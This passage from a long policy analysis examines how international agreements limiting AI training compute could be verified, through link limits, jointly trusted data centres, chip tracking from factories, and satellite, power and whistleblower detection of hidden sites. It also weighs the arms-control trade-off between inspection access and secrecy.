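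Exchanging corrections during training takes far more bandwidth than sending text. A model with 500 billion parameters needs a correction for each parameter at every training step, or about a terabyte per step if each correction takes two bytes. A token of text takes only a few bytes. A link that carried one megabyte a second could deliver 250,000 tokens a second but would need more than 11 days for one full exchange of corrections. A pod training alone for 100 days could perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the banned amount.

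The limits would need no new chips and no access to code. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment, and cameras could show whether anyone had changed them. Scher and Thiergart think the limits could be ready in less than a year, and the superintelligence treaty draft includes them as an option. The limits look like the most practical of the methods that could soon separate training from inference, because they don't rely on interpreting an ambiguous signal.

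However, links slow enough to prevent large training runs might also prevent a pod from serving images or video. Better methods of distributed training would weaken the limits. For example, if engineers could compress the corrections a thousandfold, the 11 days would fall to 17 minutes. Even with the limits in place, a pod could still make smaller improvements to an existing model, or run the automated research that some proposals want to restrict.

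Monitoring the network provides more information than limiting it, but is harder. Devices on the links between servers could record samples of the data and compare them with the declared work. Baker and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to prove from such samples that a group of chips ran only the declared program. The strongest version would monitor the links between individual chips. These links carry about ten times as much data and often use proprietary designs that manufacturers would have to change.

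### A data centre that both rivals trust

Re-running requires a computer that can read the owner's secret log. The owner won't let the verifier take the log away, and the verifier won't believe results from a computer the owner controls. Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart all therefore rely on a separate data centre that both sides trust.

A check there could proceed as follows:

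1. The owner sends in the encrypted log, including the model and its code.
2. The data centre decrypts the log and confirms that it matches the earlier commitment.
3. It re-runs random segments and performs the verifier's own tests, which may also be secret so that the owner can't prepare for them.
4. It reports only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", and the log never leaves.

The data centre that re-runs the work could be much smaller than the one under inspection, because re-running 3% of the work of 10,000 chips would need only about 300 similar chips.

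Limiting each result to a yes or no makes it impractical to copy the owner's model. A model with 500 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, contains about 8 trillion bits, so copying it through a thousand yes-or-no answers a year would take eight billion years. A few answers could still reveal a smaller secret, such as whether the model uses a particular technique, so the two sides would also have to agree on what the verifier may ask.

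In Harack and colleagues' version, the two sides build, maintain and guard the data centre together in a neutral location. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the computers in an inner room, so that it can trust the results. The owner controls the area around that room, where it can block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much data leaves.

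Both sides have to trust the hardware because a hidden function in a chip could harm either of them. One such function could copy the owner's model to where the verifier could retrieve it. Another could make the chip report "pass" when the log was false. The owner can reduce the risk of theft by sealing the building, but this doesn't prevent false results.

Inspectors can't fully verify the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues explain that such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can examine them all without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that the next chip off the production line is identical. Inspectors can examine older, simpler chips, but these are slower. The two countries could oversee the production of advanced chips together, but manufacturers such as TSMC would have to reveal valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues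 suggest running the same test on different kinds of chips and comparing the results, since tampering with all of them in the same way would be harder.

Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for a jointly verified data centre still needs to be developed. A related technique, confidential computing, has been tried in a small pilot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot did not show whether the technique would withstand a hostile government. According to Harack and colleagues, Nvidia did not design its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

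### How the main designs compare

Scher and Thiergart group their methods by three policy goals: finding out where AI chips are, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. Harack and colleagues combine a jointly verified data centre with either narrow-purpose verification devices or the confidential computing already in chips.

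Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network monitoring, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
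|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Governments strongly want an agreement, but some may spend billions on cheating | Distributed training works well, algorithms improve quickly, and even secret military uses may need checking | Violations involve thousands of chips over several months, and states are determined to hide them |
| Available soonest | Chip counts, registries and limits on links, in under a year | Simple verification devices, possibly within months | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence, with little preparation |
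| Takes longer | Re-running in a trusted data centre, one to five years | The whole system, a few years of serious effort | All three technical layers, after much more research and testing |
| Main cost | Foreign access to data centres, and limits that may slow permitted work | Unknown for network devices at full scale | About $120 billion to replace 4 million H100 chips if their security proved too weak |

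The $120 billion figure is illustrative. It assumes a price of $30,000 a chip, and would apply only if verification depended on security features that existing chips lacked. Devices outside the chips could avoid that expense, but Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might need one for every AI chip, or millions of devices. Much less has been spent on research. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work.

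The designs differ on how much governments could verify if they started immediately. Harack and colleagues say that governments can't yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. Much of the difference comes from how much secrecy each design is meant to protect. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors read code where the technology isn't ready, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that even an intelligence agency could accept. An agreement signed in the next year or so would therefore have to rely on chip counts, cameras, limits on links and extensive intrusive access.

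*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes the hardware methods as feasible in principle, though some are more developed than others. A trusted data centre could take longer to build than the pause itself, which lasts about 19 months in Gan's main example, so governments might have to start building before the pause begins.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent. But network monitoring and power sensors both send data to secured chips for analysis, so one flaw in those chips could defeat both. The layers based on people are more likely to fail for different reasons. A large AI project involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. A government could still choose a small, loyal team, and the number of witnesses will fall if companies automate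 more of their research.

Extra layers also help only if they cover every way to cheat. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a banned run at a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding one at a secret site. A country able to build a secret site could train there and face a 30% risk of being caught, however good the checks on its declared chips were.

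## Finding computing power that countries do not declare

Inspectors can check a declared data centre by visiting it, counting the chips and re-running some of the work. To check a country's claim that it has no other data centres, they have to search without knowing where to look. If they find nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how good the search was and how likely a hidden site seemed beforehand. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden site. If its search would find such a site 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 7%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 15%.

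*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect secret training runs or data centres. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and two rely on chips that report their location or any forbidden use. The other five need little or no help from the suspected country, so they are the obvious way to look for sites it has kept secret. The paper also suggests how a country might evade each method.

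| Method | What it might reveal | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment, deliveries of hardware, heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | A large unexplained load | Mask the load, or build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | More chip imports than the declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
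| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider knows | Keep the staff small and the work secret |

The list doesn't show how small a site can be before these methods stop working. Research from 2026 gives some rough answers.

### How big a hidden training run would be

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a country wants to carry one out in 100 days. Its chips are Nvidia H100s, which can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it achieves 40% of that. It needs

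10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

The power that 29,000 H100s would draw depends on how much other equipment is included. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW with their servers and network equipment, which works out at 44 MW for 29,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a lower figure of about 1 kW per chip, which gives 29 MW. The examples below assume 40 MW.

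A site of about 40 MW is small by the industry's standards. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 MW by Epoch AI's count, about 24 times as much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will use two million chips and need 9 GW. A country could therefore break a 10²⁶ limit at an ordinary-sized site, or at an even smaller one if it were willing to train for longer.

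| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | 79,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 7,900 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 790 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 79 |

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals for banning training above a certain amount of computation. The proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the choice of limit alone can make a thousandfold difference to the size of the site that inspectors must find.

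### What satellites and power records can find

Cooling equipment is the easiest part of a data centre to recognise from above. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

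Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. Their main evidence is one classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. The 10 MW estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a country is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, a range that includes the 29,000-chip run.

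Electricity records can help reveal an undeclared data centre, because it draws a high and steady load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, the largest of which draw up to 500 MW. Another country would also need the electricity company's cooperation, or a spy, to see the records. If the data centre were inside a power plant, its consumption might never appear in them.

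The number of sites to check grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. If analysts wrongly flagged 2% of innocent data centres, they would have to follow up on at most 27 of the large ones, but up to 600 if they included the small ones.

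Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. Teague and colleagues tested this claim for a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed and found that the heat would probably be undetectable from above except in shallow, calm water. Undersea cables could supply the cluster's power, since they already carry much larger loads.

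Repairs would be an obstacle to training a large model in a data center on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 29,000-chip run would be interrupted about every hour and three quarters. Many repairs require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. On the seabed, the operator would need a lot of spare equipment instead.

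Building an underwater site would also be conspicuous, because it needs pressure vessels from a few large shipyards that satellites can watch, and only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheating country would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory. Those sites might be easiest to notice during construction, when lorries, excavated soil and new power lines are visible. A country that expected an agreement could finish the work before inspectors started looking.

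### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. They expect more from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, though they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each insider had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a staff of 200 would have an 87% chance of producing at least one report that year, while a staff of 20 would have an 18% chance. The 1% figure is invented, and a government would choose people less likely to talk than average.

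Financial rewards may encourage people to report undeclared computing power. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But an engineer at a secret military site faces very different risks, and may have no safe way to contact anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews so that employees don't have to make the first approach, but inspectors wouldn't know who works at a hidden site. They could look for researchers and engineers who had left known AI companies without an obvious new job, and ask former colleagues about them.

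Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications or break into computers. They may find things that inspectors can't, but their evidence is harder for third parties to check. A government could be convinced that its rival was cheating and still be unable to prove it without exposing a source.

### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. A country can build a data centre almost anywhere, but few companies can make the chips that go inside. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced chips, and that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these firms could record each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data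 centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

In principle, the parties could then calculate what was missing:

untraced chips = chips made − chips destroyed or worn out − chips inspectors have counted

This works well for chips made after the agreement begins, but countries would start with a large stock of untracked chips. The best public data come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates the number of leading AI chips owned by the big American cloud companies, the developer xAI and Chinese customers. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures of 20.2 million chips in total, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are attributable to China in general, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Knowing the owner also doesn't reveal where the chips are, and the sites that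 Epoch AI has catalogued individually hold only about 15% of the total.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, but 34 times the 29,000 chips needed in the example. Together, a million H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three days. The count would have to be accurate to within 0.14% to rule out 29,000 missing chips.

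Most of those million chips are probably in ordinary businesses that have never published an inventory. Countries joining an agreement would have to declare them, and inspectors could compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. If the two didn't match, inspectors still wouldn't know whether someone had hidden the chips, thrown them away or made a mistake on a form.

The uncertainty is largest for China, where export controls have led to chip smuggling. Estimates use H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations with that of an H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that legal purchases from foreign companies total more than 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers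 had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total.

That would put the total at about two million. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimates about 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies appear to use. This nearly matches the newsletter's supply-side total, and the two analysts didn't share results until both had finished. The match is some reassurance, but the demand-side analyst admits to a good deal of guessing and says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The gap between two million and 2.8 million may come partly from different dates and methods, but it is equivalent to about 28 sites of the size in the example.

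A country might also defeat an inspection by moving its chips afterwards, as smugglers are alleged to have done. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes claims from unnamed sources that smugglers set up data centres outside China, waited for the inspection, then took them apart and carried the servers across the border in suitcases. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters". Whether or not this happened, a chip count is valid only for the day of the visit unless cameras or repeat inspections show that the chips have stayed.

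China's own factories are another difficulty because they make chips without TSMC. IFP estimated that a US rule allowing exports of up to a million chips would give China about four times the computing power it could produce at home in 2026, which implies domestic production equal to about 250,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei's Ascend AI chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The two estimates are compatible because SMIC also makes chips for other products, and a processor is useless for AI without enough fast memory. Together they show why inspectors would need access to SMIC's records and production lines as well as TSMC's.

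The parties could assume that every untraced chip belongs to a hidden programme when they estimate how long a breakout would take. This would be safe, but with a million chips untraced, it would make a 10²⁶ limit look useless. A better count of chips would therefore help the agreement even if it never uncovered a secret site.

### Why hidden training is getting harder to find

Countries may be able to split the chips between many sites. If the 29,000 chips in the example were spread over 100 sites, each site would have 290 chips and draw about 0.4 MW, far below what satellites can recognise. The sites would have to exchange corrections to the model, which used to require very fast connections.

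Newer training methods need much less bandwidth between sites. Engineers trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, on 20 separate groups of chips. Each group worked alone for 30 steps, then compressed its changes to the model 146-fold and sent them. If the same method worked for a model with 500 billion parameters, each site would send about 14 gigabytes at a time, which would take less than two minutes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. But nobody has shown that the method works as well for a much larger model on 100 sites, and the run would probably need more computation to reach the same result.

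Spreading out also gives inspectors more chances to find the operation. If they had a 2% chance of finding each of the 100 sites, and the chances were independent, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. At 0.1% per site, the chance would be about 10%. One site could then lead them to others through its network traffic, suppliers or staff. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that several detection methods together make it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. MIRI is a non-profit that advocates an international halt and wrote a draft agreement for one, so it has a stake in the answer. Its conclusion is most convincing if inspectors have already counted the country's chips, because the operator would still have to obtain 29,000 chips without anyone noticing.

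Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips needed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95% range was a halving every five to 14 months, or a yearly improvement of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The data stop in 2023, and the rate may be faster now that AI models do part of the research.

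If efficiency improves by a factor of k each year, the time until a run needs only a tenth of the computation is

years = ln 10 / ln k

If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold a year, this would take about 1.3 years. An agreement that kept its limit at 10²⁶ would then allow a model that needs 10²⁷ today. If the parties lowered the limit to 10²⁵ to prevent this, inspectors would have to find a run that used 2,900 chips and 4 MW. The original 40 MW site would shrink to 10 MW, where satellite detection may become unreliable, after about 15 months at the threefold rate or nine months at the sixfold rate. More efficient chips would shorten that time.

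These rates come from a period of rapid growth in compute, and a pause might slow them. One reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's plan says that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If so, a small hidden project would gain less from that progress. But the declared researchers would still make discoveries, and a hidden project could use whatever they published.

A country can also get more from a model without a large new training run, by using more computation each time the model works on a problem. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one correct answer. This takes 20 times as much computation, and helps most when something else, such as a software test, can pick out the right answer. A limit on training does not count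 this computation, and a hidden site too small to train a frontier model could still run a stolen one. Scher and Thiergart, whose proposals focus on large initial training runs, acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover later training and use.

### Would a hidden programme be large enough to matter?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, the American-Chinese pause discussed earlier, to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a secret programme beneath a hydroelectric dam, which supplies power and hides the site. The group assumes that the programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. That is 0.25% of the world's compute, and equivalent to 0.5% of the compute used for AI research. The group thinks the programme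 would advance very slowly, because compute is one of the main drivers of progress.

In absolute terms, though, 500,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, enough for 17 runs of 10²⁶. This would flagrantly violate an agreement based on a fixed limit. It might not matter much under Plan A, because the declared projects have so much more compute and can move ahead if the agreement breaks down. The result wouldn't carry over to an agreement that eliminated most of the world's AI chips, because if only two million were left, the same secret programme would have a quarter of them.

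The analysis also assumes that the secret programme can't learn too much from the declared projects. A project with few chips could still copy a better algorithm. The plan is meant to limit this by having the declared projects advance mainly by adding compute, which a spy can't copy, rather than by developing new methods.

One commenter on the group's announcement thinks this doesn't go far enough. He expects researchers who can communicate freely to discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so he would restrict the spread of research findings. Defenders of the plan replied that it already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress. The critic also proposed that China and the United States place officials in each other's AI laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of such an algorithm, and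 either could run it in secret. Counting chips would then offer little protection, because the chips inspectors could miss might be enough to run it.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that the scenario is a useful design exercise but objects that it takes the necessary political change for granted. He notes that its authors individually give the scenario only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The 48% estimate makes it less reassuring that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The programme might not need to gain that advantage while the agreement lasted, because it could keep its chips and staff ready and start ahead if the agreement collapsed.

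## What inspections reveal besides compliance

If a country let inspectors go anywhere and read everything, they would find more hidden chips and learn more about declared ones. Few governments would agree to that, even if they were complying, because a rival could use much of what the inspectors saw. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main reason countries rarely limit their weapons.

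### How much access is safe

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Most rivals could have kept the same relative strength for less money by agreeing to limits. A country that wanted a deal could let in inspectors, who can see whether it is arming if they have enough access. So the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limits, fear of cheating, seems incomplete.

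In Coe and Vaynman's model, country A monitors and country B might arm. In each period, A either offers B a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability p, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors. A can deter B from cheating if

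δ(λ + p(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k

S is how much more the deal is worth to the two countries together than the punishment that follows cheating. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under that punishment, and δ is again the weight of the next period. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is B's expected gain. With invented values of δ = 0.9, S = 1.5, G = 5 and k = 0.05, p has to be at least 22% if B has a 10% chance of success per period and 54% if it has a 20% chance, so B's rival has to watch it more closely if B can arm faster.

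A deal with inspections must meet a second condition, which is that the inspectors don't learn too much about B. What they see may help A in a war or an arms race, and if it helps enough, A will do better by breaking the deal. In that case, B will expect A to break it and will keep the inspectors out.

The one-shot game from earlier illustrates this in simplified form. Deterring B required a 50% chance of detection. Suppose A's own intelligence gives it a 30% chance of detecting a violation, and every 10 percentage points that inspections add also raise A's payoff from a race by 0.5. That payoff starts at 1, compared with 3 for mutual restraint, so inspections can add 40 points before A would rather race. Any chance of detection between 50% and 70% would then support an agreement. If every 10 points raised A's payoff from a race by 1.25 instead, A would accept at most a 46% chance of detection,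 which is too low to deter B, so no agreement would be possible.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing useful besides compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But they treat the cost of running inspections as negligible. In Gan's model of an AI pause, that cost eventually ends the agreement.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes but also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the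 United States invaded in 2003.

A government could misread a refusal to open a data centre in the same way. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman prove that a country without a deal stays closed even when everybody knows it is arming, because secrecy protects it in a conflict.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on soldiers and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain feared would reveal its low stocks of war material. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it.

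The talks on the INF Treaty show that countries can ease the trade-off. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then decided it couldn't accept them itself because they would expose secrets such as its stealth technology. In the second round, it proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. Both governments accepted this plan, even though the Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under it. The Soviet position had also changed for political reasons, because its leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

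Coe and Vaynman say the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements because the trade-off keeps countries from offering inspections that would satisfy the hawks. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a government's fear of spying is partly a political judgement.

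### Where AI training falls

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how countries develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors checking one item will probably see others. The study covers 29 cases drawn from 24 technologies, some of which count more than once because they changed over time.

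| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970. Best prospects (2 cases) | Warships, aircraft. Countries relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections (16 cases) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material. Countries accepted intrusive inspections (6 cases) | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements (5 cases) |

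Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". The only agreement in that cell, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification problems. Space technology moved into the dead zone in the 1970s. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much.

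Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the signs that a system is military are in its code, and algorithms used in one system may reveal how others work. They suggest restricting how countries use AI instead of what AI they possess, although a response to a violation would then come only after the damage.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument is weaker for limits on training, because inspectors don't have to tell military from civilian use. A run above the threshold is a violation whatever its purpose, and its scale and power use can help inspectors recognise it. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so their data do not directly test agreements on chips.

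Inspectors may confuse training with permitted work on the same chips, especially when a developer is improving a finished model or automating research.

Integration is less in doubt because, as Daley points out, one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A cap on very large training runs therefore seems most similar to the limits on warships and aircraft, which were easy to recognise but surrounded by secrets. A ban on automated AI research would be much closer to the dead zone.

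Governments could reveal less to inspectors by keeping large training runs in buildings that do no military work. The nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases. But a country could then train models at a military site exempt from inspection.

### What data-centre checks could expose

| Secret | How a check could expose it | How a rival could use it |
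|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the parameters) | Re-running training from saved checkpoints | Run the model itself |
| Training methods | Reading code, data and settings | Train better models on fewer chips |
| Timing of experiments | Dates of declared runs, changes in power use | Anticipate a new model |
| Military workloads | Logs from shared data centres | Learn which sites matter in a war |
| Capacity to mobilise compute | Chip counts, network layouts, records of failures | Estimate how fast the country could restart |

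The weights are the most valuable item for their size. A model with 500 billion parameters fits on a small portable drive, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a thief could then copy it without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material.

A stolen method could be worth more in the long run. Inspections that exposed the leader's methods would speed up diffusion in Gan's model, leaving less time to respond to a secret programme. The leader also has more methods worth stealing, so it would lose more from equal access. Checking limits on research would expose even more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including reviews of training code, and warns that some might prove undesirable.

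Organisations that work with AI companies already protect information about timing, even though it may look harmless. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) puts the schedules for evaluating unreleased models in its most restricted category, along with the name of the developer. Only the researchers directly involved have this information, and they refer to it by codename.

Checks that don't require access to code, such as counting chips or limiting the links between them, avoid the worst of these losses. They reveal how much compute a country has and how it is arranged, but not its model weights or training methods.

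### How the problems feed one another

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. He argues that several verification problems would make one another worse:

1. Fear of spying leads each country to restrict what inspectors can see.
2. Restricted access leaves doubt about compliance.
3. Opponents at home use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
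4. The higher standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

The third step relies on Gallagher's point that politicians decide how much doubt to tolerate. AI could speed up the cycle, because software that finds violations in monitoring data can also find secrets in it. Daley's example is routine compliance reports that reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A country must also consider what a rival could later learn from stored data with better software. Daley concludes that a better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

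In the earlier example, inspections could safely raise the chance of detection to 70%. If better software doubled what A learned from each inspection, this safe limit would fall to 50%, which would be just enough for deterrence. But the same software might also improve A's analysis of satellite images and other intelligence. If this raised A's chance of detection without inspections from 30% to 50%, A would not need inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help for this reason, and satellites made SALT I possible. The effect of better monitoring therefore depends on whether it improves what a country can see from outside more than what it can infer from inspections.

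Daley argues from history and gives no measurements. The cycle can end before talks collapse, as it did in the INF talks when Washington asked for less access. A government would find it harder to ask for less access if a single secret training run could be decisive.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring should separate information about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

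Inspections can reveal less if instruments report only a narrow result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a neutron detector that INF inspectors used to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that some more detailed scans of warheads contain so much data that it is hard to prove they are free of secrets. Weapons laboratories have therefore developed information barriers, which collect the sensitive data but keep it inside a protected system. The mutually trusted data centre would apply the same idea to AI.

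Even a yes-or-no result can reveal other information. If a data centre issued a certificate after every training run, the dates would show when a laboratory was experimenting. The data centre could avoid this by issuing one every week, whether or not it had trained anything.

Cryptography could reduce the need to show inspectors the data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else (*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, 2026). Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose using such proofs to track warheads without intrusive inspections. For AI, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and proofs that each step of a training run used the declared data and weights. The step proofs can be combined into one certificate for the whole run.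 However, *OVIG* (2026) says that current methods remain resource-intensive and hard to use at scale for training large models. Inspectors would also need compute accounting to rule out other runs on the same chips.

In some designs, the verifier can also check less when the owner withholds information. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a permanent record of a training run that a verifier can use to check what data went into the model. A verifier with access to both the model and the training data can guard against data being wrongly included or left out, but one with access to only the finished model can guard only against data being wrongly included.

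Even a zero-knowledge system may give away some information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking answers from commercial AI services, lists what it still discloses, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its output, when the company updates the model, and declared outages. Companies already show customers some of this. But Daley warns that for a military data centre, patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

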